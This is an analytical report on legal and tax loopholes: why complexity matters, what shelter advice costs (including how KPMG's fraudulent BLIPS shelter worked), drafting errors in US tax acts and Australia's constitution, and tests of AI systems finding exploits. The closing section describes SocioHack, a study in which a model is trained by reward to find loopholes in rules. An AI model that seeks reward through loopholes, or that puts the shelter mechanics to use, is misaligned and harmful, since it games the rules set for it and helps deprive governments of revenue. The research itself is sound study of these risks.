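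Some of the law's complexity comes from earlier attempts to close loopholes. The Tax Foundation reports that in the 2020 survey, transfer pricing ranked as the most complex area of the tax code in almost two-thirds of countries. Transfer pricing rules limit companies' ability to shift profits through the prices their subsidiaries charge each other. General anti-avoidance rules, which let authorities reject arrangements whose main aim is to save tax, ranked second. Rules that tax a parent company on some of its foreign subsidiaries' profits ranked third. *Tax Complexity in Australia* (Hoppe, 2020) found that Australia's tax code was considerably more complex than the average for other OECD countries, mainly because of its anti-avoidance legislation.

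If complex tax codes and heavy avoidance occur together, the avoidance may have come first. Some complexity also protects rules without making loopholes harder to find. A general anti-avoidance rule, for example, makes the code longer but protects other rules because it can defeat an exploit after somebody has found it.

### Who does complexity stop?

Evidence that complex laws cause more avoidance is thin. Francois and Vicard (2023), in *Tax Avoidance and the Complexity of Multinational Enterprises*, study a related question, but they measure the complexity of companies, not of statutes. They use the average number of layers of ownership between a group's headquarters and its subsidiaries. Subsidiaries of more complex groups were more likely to report profits close to zero, and only the more complex groups shifted profits away from high-tax countries.

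This fits the idea that exploits come from combinations, since every extra layer can bring another country's rules into play. But a group may have added the layers because it needed them to carry out an exploit it had already found. The finding also doesn't show whether the groups with simple structures were unaware of the exploits or just unable to use them.

Giese, Koch and Sureth-Sloane measure the complexity of the law in *Tax Complexity and Tax Risk* (2024, revised May 2026). They studied 345 European multinationals and more than 15,780 of their tax employees, traced through LinkedIn profiles. By tax risk they mean unpredictability, such as how much a company's effective tax rate varies over three years. When tax law in a company's countries was one standard deviation more complex on average, the company's tax risk was 9.3% higher than the sample mean.

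A company could have high tax risk because it uses aggressive exploits that sometimes fail, or because it honestly can't tell what it owes. Giese and colleagues consider the effect of tax complexity on avoidance ambiguous even in theory, because unclear rules give companies more room to avoid tax, but complex systems may also have stricter rules.

The companies employed more tax staff where the law was more complex. An increase of one standard deviation in complexity was associated with 0.26 more tax employees per foreign country, or 28% of the average. These employees offset less than 10% of the added risk, so even companies with their own specialists find complex law hard to manage. Much of the work has little to do with finding loopholes. In an interview quoted in the study, a tax adviser described a large manufacturer in Brazil where several hundred people worked only on tax assessment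 notices.

Smaller companies are worse off. Construction Dive, a trade news site, reports that 21 corporations in a Tax Foundation survey spent an average of $25.6 million complying with income tax rules in 2022 or 2023. The survey found signs of economies of scale, which would leave smaller companies with a disproportionate burden. The sample was small and made up of relatively large companies, but the result is plausible because a company with one employee has to understand many of the same rules as a company with 10,000.

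Complexity therefore seems mainly to make loopholes expensive to find, and large companies already pay for that search. AI that reads faster would make more difference to small businesses and households, although complexity also stops many of them from claiming money they are legally owed.

### What changes when a machine can read everything

An AI system can remove most of the cost of reading statutes. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million words, reading the 2010 Code would cost about $120 instead of $2 million.

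Machines can still misread complex law. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (April 2026) evaluated systems that turn legal text into formal decision models and scored the results on structural similarity. With longer sentences, the score fell from 0.56 to 0.22 for one kind of model and from 0.59 to 0.39 for the other. References to other laws affected only the first kind. Better AI systems should reduce these errors, so any protection that complexity gives against automated searches for loopholes is probably temporary.

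The number of combinations is a more lasting obstacle. At a tenth of a cent per check, testing every pair of sections in the 2010 Code would cost about $1.3 million, which a large advisory firm could afford. Testing every group of three would cost about $21 billion. If the price per check fell another thousandfold, testing groups of three would cost about $21 million, but testing groups of four would still be out of reach.

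Limiting the search to pairs of provisions joined by a citation would cost about $86, but it would miss the shared definitions and other unwritten links that Coupette and colleagues leave out. A planner or a machine can also start from a desired result, such as a deduction with no matching income, and look for provisions that might produce it. How much protection complexity still offers then depends on how well the machine guesses which provisions belong together. The last loopholes to be found would be those that need several provisions from different countries' laws, with nothing in the wording to connect them.

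## What does it cost to buy tax and legal structuring advice?

The price of tax advice gives some idea of how much could change if finding exploits became cheap. If most of a fee pays for finding an exploit, AI could remove most of the fee. But clients also pay for documents, bank loans, legal opinions and somebody to blame if the plan fails. In the best-documented cases, these cost much more than the idea.

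### How much of the industry looks for exploits?

Law firms in the United States take in roughly $400 billion a year. Most of it comes from lawsuits, company mergers, property sales, divorces and other work that has little to do with loopholes. The four largest accounting networks, Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG, earned about $220 billion worldwide in their 2025 financial years, and roughly a fifth of that, about $45 billion, came from tax and legal work. The firms don't report how much of the $45 billion was for exploits, but much of it pays for preparing returns, documenting transfer prices and arguing with tax authorities.

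KPMG's history allows a rough estimate of how much tax-advice revenue comes from exploits. In 2003 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that KPMG had earned $124 million from four tax shelters, which are arrangements designed mainly to reduce tax. KPMG's American tax practice earned around $1 billion a year during the five or so years it sold them, so the four shelters brought in 2% or 3% of its revenue. The true share for exploits must have been higher, because KPMG had more than 500 tax products, though many of them were probably ordinary tax planning.

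If exploits account for between 2.5% and 25% of the $45 billion, clients of the four networks spend between $1 billion and $11 billion a year on them. If a tenth of that pays for finding the exploits, the search costs between $100 million and $1 billion a year. The tenth is a guess, and KPMG around 2000 was not a typical firm. The estimate also leaves out law firms, banks and companies' own tax departments. Still, it suggests that the search for exploits is a small part of the advice industry.

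The amount of tax at stake is no easier to establish. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) cites the IRS as saying that tax-minimisation schemes cost the US government over $600 billion a year. The IRS number is an estimate of the tax gap, which is the tax that people owe but don't pay on time. It includes tax on undeclared cash income and tax bills that people leave unpaid. It excludes all tax avoided through exploits that work, because that tax isn't owed.

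### The price of one exploit

For their study, Blair-Stanek and colleagues reconstructed 36 known American tax strategies. They write that many specialists bill more than $1,000 an hour and that each strategy took at least nine hours of expert work to construct and verify. At $1,000 an hour, that work would cost at least $9,000 per strategy and $324,000 for all 36.

The experts spent these hours on strategies that other people had already invented. Of the 36 strategies, 29 came from the IRS's public list of transactions it considers abusive, and most of the others came from court decisions and well-known flaws in the 2017 tax law. None of the public descriptions contained enough detail for a taxpayer to carry out the strategy, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues assume the IRS prefers it that way. The experts had to work out the missing steps and explain why each one arguably worked. So $9,000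 is a minimum price for turning a known idea into a usable plan. Inventing the idea may have cost far more, especially if the inventor tried many others that failed.

The dataset also leaves out strategies that depend on uncertain valuations, such as a high appraisal of a donated painting. Clients who use these strategies are paying for a favourable valuation, so reading statutes faster would help them little.

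KPMG's clients paid much more than $9,000. The Senate investigation reported how many clients bought each of the four shelters and what KPMG earned from them:

| Shelter | Clients | KPMG's fees | Average per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP | 80 | $17 million | $213,000 |
| OPIS | 111 | $28 million | $252,000 |
| BLIPS | 186 | $53 million | $285,000 |
| SC2 | 58 | $26 million | $448,000 |

Clients who bought BLIPS were paying for a tax loss. A client who wanted a $20 million loss borrowed $50 million at an interest rate well above the market's. In return for the high rate, the bank paid the client an extra $20 million in cash, called a premium. The client put the $70 million into a partnership, along with $1.4 million of their own, and the partnership took over the debt. In calculating the cost of the partnership stake, the client subtracted the $50 million loan but not the obligation to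 repay the premium. On paper, a stake worth about $1.4 million had therefore cost $21.4 million. The client left the partnership a few months later and claimed a loss of about $20 million.

On a $20 million loss, KPMG charged 1.25%, or $250,000. The client contributed about $1.4 million in total, or 7% of the loss, and the rest of that money went to the bank, the investment advisers and the trades that made the arrangement look like an investment. If the loss offset capital gains taxed at 20%, the client saved $4 million. Ignoring penalties and assuming the whole contribution was spent, BLIPS was worth buying if it had more than a 35% chance of surviving. Without KPMG's fee, the threshold would have been about 29%, so finding the idea for free would have made only a modest difference to whether a client should buy, even if the fee paid for nothing else.

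BLIPS is a weak example because it was not a sound exploit. KPMG admitted in 2005 that FLIP, OPIS and BLIPS were fraudulent. A legitimate exploit might need fewer accomplices and less disguise, so the idea could make up more of its cost. Bankman (1999) noted in *The New Market in Corporate Tax Shelters* that the line between abusive shelters and legitimate transactions is often unclear, so it is hard to say how many of the other shelters from that period were sound.

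### How did sellers get paid for an idea?

Because exploits are easy to copy, an inventor who spent $200,000 searching for one needed to keep the idea from spreading, or at least to collect the money before it spread.

Many sellers made their clients promise to keep tax shelters confidential. *Characteristics of Corporate Tax Shelters*, an IRS guide, lists confidentiality among the typical features of a corporate shelter, alongside marketing and high transaction costs. A seller might want secrecy to protect an idea that rivals couldn't easily find themselves. But secrecy also made the IRS less likely to hear about a shelter and challenge it, and a seller could want it for that reason alone. The agreements therefore don't establish that exploits were hard to find.

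In a 1997 act, Congress required sellers to register a corporate tax shelter with the IRS if they offered it under a confidentiality agreement and stood to earn more than $100,000 in fees. Johnson (1998) argued that almost every corporate decision met the statutory definition of a tax shelter, though the remedies were modest. When the government issued regulations on registration in 2000, the law firm Simpson Thacher told clients that sellers might drop their confidentiality agreements, or even expressly permit disclosure, to avoid registering.

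Comparing fees before and after sellers dropped their secrecy agreements would be better evidence of the idea's value than the agreements themselves. If fees fell sharply, the idea was probably worth a lot, but if they stayed the same, customers must have been paying for more than the idea. The comparison would have to allow for the greater risk of an IRS challenge.

Registration was also easy to ignore. KPMG didn't register OPIS after a partner calculated in an internal memo that the firm would earn about $360,000 from an average deal and risk at most $31,000 in penalties by not registering. Later rules required clients to disclose a transaction if they had paid an adviser more than a minimum fee and accepted limits on what they could reveal about its tax treatment. *Tax Shelter Transactions*, an article on those rules, notes that ordinary business deals and legal settlements often involve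 legal fees above $50,000. You therefore can't tell from a large fee whether a deal is an exploit or just complicated.

Sellers also recovered the cost of an idea through contingent fees. The client paid a share of the tax saved, or got the fee back if the authorities rejected the claim. Such fees help a client who can't judge whether an exploit will work. For example, if an exploit has a 50% chance of working, a flat fee of $4,000 costs the same on average as a fee of $8,000 payable only on success. If the chance is 10%, the seller still collects $4,000 under the flat fee but expects only $800 under the contingent one. A seller who offers the contingent fee therefore probably thinks the exploit will work, or at least expects nobody to examine it.

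American inventors could also patent tax strategies after 1998, when a federal appeals court allowed patents on business methods. One well-known patent, granted in 2003, covered a way of putting stock options into a trust so that they passed to heirs with little gift tax. Its owner sued an executive of the insurer Aetna for using the method, and they settled in 2007. Congress ended new patents of this kind in 2011 by providing that a strategy for reducing tax could no longer count as new under patent law.

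Anyone who patents an exploit has to publish the method, so the IRS and competitors can read it, but nobody else may use it without permission for up to 20 years. A patented exploit could therefore do less damage to a rule than an unpatented one. Patents also gave people a reason to spend more on looking for exploits. Cheap AI search makes that incentive less important, because an inventor who spends $200 to find an exploit doesn't need 20 years of exclusive use to recover the money.

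### What the Norwegian shelter shows about knowledge

The Norwegian holding-company shelter described earlier spread without a promoter's secrecy agreement. More than 8% of Norwegian shareholders used it in 2005, the year before Norway began taxing dividends and capital gains that had largely escaped tax. Alstadsæter and colleagues used government records to trace its spread through families.

Relatives tend to have similar wealth and similar attitudes to tax, so they might use the same shelter without ever discussing it. To account for this, Alstadsæter and colleagues used the fact that people could use the shelter only if their share of a company was above a cut-off. People just above the cut-off should otherwise resemble people just below it, but the relatives of those just above used the shelter more often. The likely reason is that someone in the family had been able to use it.

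The effect doesn't prove that knowledge was scarce, because a relative's example could also reduce the stigma of using the shelter or the cost of setting it up. Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at shareholders whose accountants had already used the shelter for other clients. Those shareholders presumably knew about it or could easily have found out. If a relative's example affected them as much as it affected other shareholders, ignorance would be a poor explanation.

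The Norwegian case also involved very little legal invention. The option was in the published transition rules, and a competent tax adviser could have explained it in a few minutes. If people did hold back out of ignorance, they didn't know that the rule applied to them and was worth using before the end of the year. An AI assistant with access to a person's finances could tell them this without discovering anything new. Easier search might therefore first spread exploits that specialists already know.

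### What does a fee prove?

KPMG's fee for the BLIPS tax shelter was a percentage of the loss the client wanted, so a client who wanted a $40 million loss paid twice as much as one who wanted $20 million, for the same idea. That is hard to explain as payment for the work of finding the shelter. KPMG was charging according to what the shelter was worth to the client, as a company with few competitors usually can.

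For a client who can't find the exploit alone, KPMG's fee is the cost of discovering it, however little KPMG spent. AI could reduce this cost by giving clients an alternative to the seller, even if the seller's own search became no cheaper.

However, some of the fee pays for a signed opinion, which has its own value. According to Blair-Stanek and colleagues, a taxpayer who discloses a strategy can potentially avoid penalties if it had a "reasonable basis" in the law, even if it would fail in court. Advisers often work through an argument with a colleague until it meets that standard. In the earlier example of an exploit with a 50% chance of survival, failure brought a $10,000 penalty, so an opinion that reliably prevented the penalty would be worth $5,000 to each user. For the version with a 25% chance, it would be worth $7,500, just enough to raise the user's expected return from a loss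 to zero.

An AI system can write the same legal analysis, but a client may also want a professional who carries insurance and can be sued. A finance director may want to tell the board that a respected firm approved the plan. These services would keep their value even if everyone knew the exploit. They could become more valuable, because clients would have many more candidate exploits to choose from and no obvious way to tell which were safe.

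Part of the fee also covers marketing. KPMG ran a telemarketing centre in Fort Wayne, Indiana, to find clients. A firm wouldn't need to make cold calls if customers were already looking for its product, so the calls suggest that potential clients didn't know about it. They don't show whether the product was difficult for KPMG to invent.

The publication test described earlier would also work for prices, by comparing what clients paid for a strategy before and after its publication. The IRS's list of abusive transactions would be a bad source for this test because listing a strategy both publicizes it and warns that the IRS will challenge anyone who uses it. Either effect could lower the price. A strategy described in a patent or professional journal, without an official warning, would give a cleaner result.

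### Has AI made advice cheaper?

Large American law firms raised their hourly rates faster than inflation in 2025, when many of their lawyers were already using AI. A client's bill can still fall if the lawyer works fewer hours. If AI does seven of the nine hours of work on a known tax strategy and the lawyer's rate rises from $1,000 to $1,100, the bill falls from $9,000 to $2,200. The higher rate might be reasonable if the lawyer's remaining work is mostly difficult judgments.

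Clients have started to ask for a share of the savings from AI. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that KPMG's international organisation had pressed its own auditor, Grant Thornton, to charge less, arguing that AI should make audits cheaper. The fee had fallen by about 14%, from $416,000 to $357,000. KPMG knows better than most clients how many hours an audit takes, but an audit is a different service from tax structuring, and one client's negotiation proves little about the market.

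Fees could also stay high while AI made exploits much more widely available. A business owner who could save $5,000 in tax would never have paid a specialist $9,000, so no adviser loses a sale when the owner asks an AI system instead, and surveys of law firms' prices would not record the change. Blair-Stanek and colleagues report that one AI model produced an apparently new tax strategy during their experiments, which they say normally takes expensive specialists a great deal of effort. If people without advisers start to use such strategies, the change should appear in tax returns before it appears in advisers' invoices.

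## How quickly are drafting mistakes in statutes found and used?

If a mistake in a new tax law is worth enough money, experts may find it before the law passes. Other mistakes last for decades, although anyone could have found them in an afternoon. Easier search might change a lot for old rules that nobody checks, but it would change little for a statute that thousands of advisers already read.

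### Black liquor

In a 2005 highway bill, Congress created a tax credit of 50 cents a gallon for alternative fuels. The Senate Finance Committee's *Prohibition on Alternative Fuel Credit and Alternative Fuel Mixture Credit* explains that a company could also claim the credit for mixing an alternative fuel with diesel and burning the mixture in its own furnace. The mixture needed only 0.1% diesel, and the total credit a company could claim had no limit.

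Paper mills make a by-product called black liquor when they turn wood into pulp, and they had burned it for power since the 1930s. They only had to add diesel to it to qualify for the credit. Mixing one gallon of diesel with 999 gallons of black liquor earned $499.50. The credit was meant to encourage mills to replace fossil fuel, but it paid them to burn slightly more.

Some paper companies realised this in late 2008, according to the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper. Verso Paper received $29.7 million for a single mill for the last quarter of that year. At that rate, the credit would have covered the cost of a $200,000 search in less than a day. An analyst quoted by Dead Tree Edition (2009), a trade blog, said that by April 2009 most, and perhaps all, American kraft pulp mills were receiving the credit or had applied for it.

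It took three years for anyone to notice a loophole worth billions, apparently in part because black liquor didn't qualify at first. The 2005 definition covered liquid hydrocarbons made from biomass, and a package of technical corrections in December 2007 changed "hydrocarbons" to "fuel". If that change made black liquor eligible, then a correction created the loophole, and the mills noticed it within about a year.

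The Finance Committee's proposal would have denied the credit to fuel made from pulp by-products, but the mills kept claiming it until it expired at the end of 2009. Natural Resources Canada's *U.S. tax credits continue to pay out* (2013) estimates that they received around $9 billion, including $6.5 billion that went to at least 21 listed companies. The IRS could have resisted, as it did with the early property tax payments, but the industry and its accountants persuaded it to accept black liquor as an alternative fuel, according to a news report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Paper Industry Profits from 'Black Liquor' Tax Credits*.

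The companies then found further tax benefits. In June 2010 the IRS ruled that black liquor from 2009 could qualify for a separate credit for biofuel producers, though not for gallons that had already earned the first credit. Dead Tree Edition (2010) put the theoretical value at more than $10 billion. International Paper later amended its 2009 tax return to argue that its $1.7 billion in credits wasn't taxable income, a claim worth up to $580 million (Martin 2012, *Some Paper Companies*).

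### The 2017 tax act

House Republicans introduced their tax bill on November 2, 2017, and the president signed the final act on December 22. On December 7, while Congress was still working on it, thirteen tax specialists, most of them law professors, posted a paper called *The Games They Will Play*. The group included Reuven Avi-Yonah, Lily Batchelder and Daniel Hemel. They listed ways to exploit the bill:

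- High earners could leave their income in a corporation, which would pay a much lower tax rate than they did.
- Law firm partners, whose income didn't qualify for a new deduction, could move the firm's building into a separate company and pay it rent that did.
- States could give people tax credits for "donations" to the state, so that residents could deduct as charity what they could no longer deduct as state tax.

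If each of the thirteen specialists had spent 60 hours on the paper and charged $1,000 an hour, the list would have cost $780,000. That is trivial next to the act's official cost of about $1.5 trillion over ten years. The specialists worked for free, but their training cost far more than $780,000, and few statutes attract that many unpaid experts.

Publishing the list also helped the government. By mid-2019, the Treasury had issued regulations against the donation scheme and some ways of splitting up a firm.

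Other people found effects of the act that its drafters hadn't intended. The "grain glitch" let farmers deduct 20% of their gross sales if they sold to a cooperative, but only 20% of their profit if they sold to a private company. A farmer with $500,000 in sales and $400,000 in costs could deduct the whole $100,000 profit by selling to a cooperative, and so pay no income tax, but could deduct only $20,000 by selling to a private company. Private grain buyers, who stood to lose their suppliers, were complaining by early January 2018. Congress fixed the error in March and backdated the fix to the start of the year.

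The drafting mistake known as the "retail glitch" hurt taxpayers. Congress meant to let shops and restaurants deduct the cost of renovations immediately, but the drafters left out the line that would have made such work eligible. A restaurant that spent $390,000 on a new interior could deduct only about $10,000 a year for 39 years. Accountants noticed within months, because the official explanation of the act described a rule that the text didn't contain. Congress did not correct the mistake until March 2020, when it included a backdated fix in a pandemic relief law.

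### Gaps between dates

The same act let American companies deduct dividends from foreign subsidiaries and put a new tax on many of those subsidiaries' profits. The deduction started on January 1, 2018, but the new tax started with each subsidiary's next tax year, which could be many months later. Kerrigan (2026), in *Siemens Medical Solutions USA, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, traces the gap to the two chambers' bills. The Senate bill tied both provisions to the company's tax year, but the final act took the deduction's start date from the House bill.

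Varian, a medical equipment maker, benefited from a related gap. If a company claims a credit for tax its foreign subsidiary has paid, American law treats that tax as an extra dividend. So if a subsidiary earns $100 and pays $15 in foreign tax, the parent reports $100, even though it can receive at most $85. The 2017 act barred companies from deducting this extra dividend, but the bar also started with the subsidiary's next tax year. Varian's year ran from September 30, 2017, to September 28, 2018, so the deduction applied to it for about nine months before the bar took effect.

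Varian deducted about $60 million on its tax return without having to rearrange anything, and asked for about $100 million more when the dispute reached court. In January 2019 the departing chairman of the House tax committee published a draft correction, but Congress never acted on it. The Treasury then tried to close the gap by regulation. In *Varian Medical Systems, Inc. and Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (Toro, 2024), the US Tax Court ruled that a regulation couldn't override the clear words of the statute.

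Varian's victory was smaller than it first appeared. In a second *Varian* opinion in April, Toro (2026) disallowed almost two-thirds of the deduction because Varian hadn't held the shares of some subsidiaries directly. The court had also ruled that Varian had to give up part of its foreign tax credits. Bloomberg Tax's *Varian Owes $7 Million After Tax Court Sunk Dividend Deductions* (2026) reports that the final decision in June left the company owing $7.3 million for 2018.

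Siemens Medical Solutions did better. One of its Dutch affiliates sold two subsidiaries within the Siemens group during the gap, in April and August 2018, and later paid a large dividend. The IRS disallowed $315 million of the resulting deduction under another Treasury regulation, but in July 2026 the Tax Court allowed the full deduction, with no dissents. The tax in dispute was only about $7 million, so the size of a deduction can greatly overstate the revenue at stake.

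Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, used a different mismatch. American companies owed tax on certain profits of a foreign subsidiary only if they owned it on the last day of its tax year. If a company sold the subsidiary to a foreign buyer before that day, the profits could go untaxed. According to the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), Liberty Global's American arm began exploring this in June 2018, six months after the act became law. Its plan, "Project Soy", created $4.8 billion of profits on paper in a Belgian subsidiary. The group then sold its stake in the subsidiary to its British parent in the last days of December. Because of the paper profits, the company could treat its $2.4 billion gain on the sale as a dividend and deduct all of it.

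Liberty Global's plan went through sixteen versions, with help from tax advisers in the United States and Europe. Most of that work came after someone had spotted the mismatch, so an easier search would have saved the company little work. Its executives also followed the news closely, because they knew the Treasury had until the end of June 2019 to close the gap retroactively. The Treasury issued a regulation that month, but a district court threw it out because the Treasury had skipped the required public comment.

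Liberty Global still lost its claim for a refund of about $110 million. In April 2026 the Tenth Circuit rejected the claim under the economic substance doctrine, which lets courts disregard transactions that serve no real purpose except saving tax. Liberty Global had admitted that the first three steps of its plan fitted that description. On August 17 the court declined to rehear the case, with three judges dissenting. Congress had by then dropped the last-day rule in its 2025 tax and spending act, but the change covers only tax years beginning after 2025, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton. The rule therefore stayed in force for more than seven years after the discovery of the mismatch.

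### The 2025 act

The 2025 act contained new mistakes. One provision makes states pay up to 15% of the cost of food aid from late 2027 if they make too many payment errors. To win votes from Alaska's senators, the act delays this for states with the highest error rates, roughly those above 13.3%. A state with a rate of 13% could therefore benefit from making more errors. If it handed out $1 billion a year, each year of delay would save it $150 million. Democratic senators pointed this out before the bill passed.

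The act also created savings accounts for children but left out a sentence like the one that exempts ordinary gifts to college savings plans from gift tax paperwork. Read literally, the act seemed to require a grandparent who put $100 into a child's account to file a gift tax return. Tax lawyers noticed within months, though nobody could profit from the mistake.

A limit on gambling losses caused more anger than either. From 2026, gamblers can deduct only 90% of their losses, so someone who wins $100,000 and loses $100,000 in the same year owes tax on $10,000. Poker players spotted the limit within days after it appeared in the Senate bill. It probably wasn't a drafting error, since it was in the bill to raise money.

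### Australia's dual citizens

Section 44(i) of the Australian constitution, in force since 1901, bars citizens of a foreign power from sitting in Parliament. Many countries give citizenship automatically to people born there or to the children of their citizens, so an Australian politician can be a foreign citizen without knowing it.

In July 2017 John Cameron, a barrister in Perth, checked whether Scott Ludlam, a senator born in New Zealand, was still a citizen there, and found that he was. Ludlam resigned after nine years in the Senate. Four days later another senator, Larissa Waters, resigned after finding that she was still Canadian. Politicians of all parties began checking where their parents were born. In October the High Court disqualified five of the seven politicians whose cases it heard, including the deputy prime minister, Barnaby Joyce, whose father was born in New Zealand.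 The government lost its one-seat majority until Joyce won his seat back in December. Another ruling in May 2018 led to more resignations and by-elections, bringing the number of politicians who had resigned or been disqualified to fifteen.

Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, use the dual-citizenship crisis as their main example of a hidden legal flaw with immediate effects. They say the disruption lasted about 18 months and describe the discovery as a sudden realisation of what existing law required. But lawyers already knew what it required. In 1992 and 1999 the High Court had ruled against dual citizens who stood for election, and parliamentary committees had recommended changing the section. People didn't know which sitting members it disqualified.

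The problem had also changed since 1901. Australia had no citizenship of its own until 1949, and for much of the century its courts wouldn't have regarded Britain as a foreign power. Ludlam's nine years in the Senate are therefore a better measure of how long a checkable defect lasted than the 116 years since the constitution took effect.

Cameron's search needed only a birthplace and an inquiry to another government. Political parties had a strong reason to check their opponents in the same way, since a single seat could decide who governed. They may have held back because they assumed the other side had checked its own candidates, or because they feared what a search of their own members would find. The section remains in the constitution because only a referendum can remove it. Parliament instead set up a register of members' citizenship and later required candidates to answer questions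 about their family history.

Sadler and Sherburn give other examples, including New Zealand's discovery in 2013 that officials had been administering oaths of office incorrectly. In the 1890s, the US Congress put all of Yellowstone National Park in Wyoming's federal court district, including an uninhabited strip that lies in Idaho. The Constitution entitles defendants to a jury from the state and district where the crime took place, and nobody lives in that strip to serve on one. Brian Kalt, a law professor, pointed out in 2005 that someone might therefore get away with murder there. Twenty years later, Congress hadn't fixed the mistake, and nobody was known to have used it.

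### What the known cases leave out

| Error | Became law | Noticed | First used | Repaired | At stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black liquor | 2005, probably widened in December 2007 | Late 2008 | Late 2008 | Credit expired at end of 2009 | About $9 billion |
| Grain glitch | December 2017 | By early January 2018 | Unclear | March 2018, backdated | Some farmers' whole income tax |
| Retail glitch | December 2017 | Early 2018 | Nobody could profit | March 2020, backdated | Immediate deduction for renovations |
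| Varian's gap | December 2017 | By January 2019 | 2018 tax year | Regulation failed; gap ended as new tax years began | About $160 million in deductions |
| Siemens's gap | December 2017 | By June 2019 | 2018 sales, 2019 dividend | Regulation failed; gap ended as new tax years began | $315 million in deductions |
| Liberty Global's mismatch | December 2017 | By June 2018 | December 2018 | 2025 act, from 2026 | $2.4 billion deduction |
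| Australian dual citizenship | 1901 | Rule known by 1992; members affected from July 2017 | July 2017 | Constitution unchanged; new checks on candidates | Fifteen seats |

People found most of these errors within about a year, but the table includes only errors that somebody found. Suppose a statute has 100 errors. Twenty are valuable, and people find them after a year on average. Each of the other 80 has a 1% chance of being found in any year. After eight years, people will have found about 26 errors, with an average wait of less than two years. The average wait for all 100 is about 80 years.

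The discovery dates in the table could also be too late. Liberty Global's planning became public because the company sued for a refund and had to hand over its documents. A company that used the same mismatch and settled with the IRS, or was never audited, would leave no public record. Errors in general are therefore harder to find than the known cases suggest, though valuable ones may be easier to find.

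Researchers could get a fairer estimate by taking a random sample of old provisions and paying lawyers to look for mistakes in them, whether or not anyone had complained. The AI search that found void German regulations is closer to this method than any list of famous cases. Researchers could also trace when someone first reported each error behind every technical correction Congress has passed, though this would still miss errors that nobody reported.

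Even with these gaps, the cases suggest that people find errors quickly when they are already reading the text because they have money at stake. Private grain buyers noticed a rule that favoured their competitors, and retailers noticed a deduction they didn't get. High stakes weren't enough in Australia, where the check was easy but it was nobody's job to make it. Inattention gave more protection there than the difficulty of the search did, and an AI system that routinely checked every old rule against every new fact would remove that protection.

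Errors in the 2017 tax act took longer to repair than to find. Congress fixed the grain glitch in three months, after an organised industry complained, but it left the retail glitch unfixed for more than two years and never passed the draft correction for Varian's gap. If AI found ten times as many errors in the next tax act, many of them would probably also have to wait for Congress to correct them.

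## Can AI systems find exploits in legal rules, and how reliably?

AI systems have been finding exploits in legal rules since at least 2024, including a few that nobody seems to have recorded before. But most of the tax strategies they invented in tests didn't fully work, and the systems were poor at telling which ones did. Most of the published tests used models that were out of date by late 2026, so current systems probably succeed more often.

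### Rediscovering known loopholes

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can find loopholes in old rules that people later had to close. It takes 32 real sets of rules, including the American rules on share trading by company insiders and airlines' ticket conditions, removes the later patches, and turns each set into a game that awards points for a good outcome, such as a cheap flight. It adds 20 invented settings with planted loopholes and a fantasy or science fiction version of each, making a collection of 72 settings called SocioHack.

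Nobody told the model to look for loopholes. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scores well. Each round had four steps:

1. The model read the rules, the points system and any patches so far, and wrote six plans in ordinary prose.
2. A second model acted as a hidden simulator. It matched each plan to a fixed list of possible actions, worked out the consequences and added up the points. The first model never saw the list or the formulas for the consequences.
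3. A plan that broke a patch earned nothing. Any other plan earned half a point, up to one more point for its rank among the six, and another half point if it beat the best score so far.
4. The training shifted the model towards the plans with the highest rewards. Each successful exploit became a new patch, which the model had to respect in the next round.

The main model was Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model from July 2025 that anyone can download, and the simulator was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025. After ten rounds, or 60 plans per setting, the trained model had found the loopholes behind 61.25% of the real patches. Of the exploits it produced, 90.85% matched a loophole that somebody later closed.

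Liu and colleagues also tried three methods that used the same number of plans without training the model. The table gives the share of patches each method recovered.

| Method | Real rules | Invented settings | Fictional versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repeated sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
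| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Plain sampling, which means asking the untrained model for 60 plans, recovered more than half of the real patches, so most of the ability was there before training. In the fictional settings, the trained model did worse than plain sampling. The untrained result matters more for judging how hard search is, because anyone with a decent computer can ask a free model for 60 plans. Four newer but smaller models, from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, recovered between 46% and 52% of the real patches after the same training.

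In an earlier project, *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) searched for loopholes without a language model. They translated about a dozen legal sources into formal rules that a computer can apply, and imagined an American company with a patent that could earn $1.13 billion across four countries. A program then tried thousands of ways to set up subsidiaries, license the patent between them and file the tax returns.

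All the completed structures did the same business, so a neutral tax system would have left them with roughly the same profit, but their profits fell into distinct levels. Structures in the most profitable group used each of two Dutch tax provisions about three times on average, while those in the other groups used them less than once. A second program found that the best structures all had an Irish company managed from Bermuda, which licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the rest of the corporate group. This was the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, which American companies had used for about 20 years.

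Fratrič and colleagues knew which scheme they hoped to find and chose the laws accordingly. To search another area of law, someone would have to translate those laws for the program too, and the language models the researchers tried were too unreliable at this. They describe translation as the main bottleneck. Once the translation is right, the results need almost no checking, because the program can't propose a structure that breaks the translated rules. Language models can search any statute without this translation, but someone has to check what they find.

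### Did the models already know the answers?

The 32 sets of real rules in SocioHack came from news reports, forums and policy documents, and the models had probably read about many of the loopholes. One plan for the airline setting recommends "hidden city" ticketing, in which a passenger buys a ticket to a city beyond their real destination because it costs less, gets off at the stopover and skips the last flight. Frequent flyers know this trick well, and the plan uses their name for it. It also recommends carrying only hand luggage, comparing fuel surcharges and keeping frequent-flyer accounts away from unusual bookings. The plan counted as a match for nine of the ten patches in that setting, so a list of well-known travel tips can score very well on this test.

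The setting for American drug patents raises the same doubt. The trained model found exploits there in roughly the order in which the authorities had dealt with them:

- Drug companies used repeated 30-month delays to hold up a rival's generic drug, until Congress limited them to one in 2003.
- They paid the rival to stay off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013.
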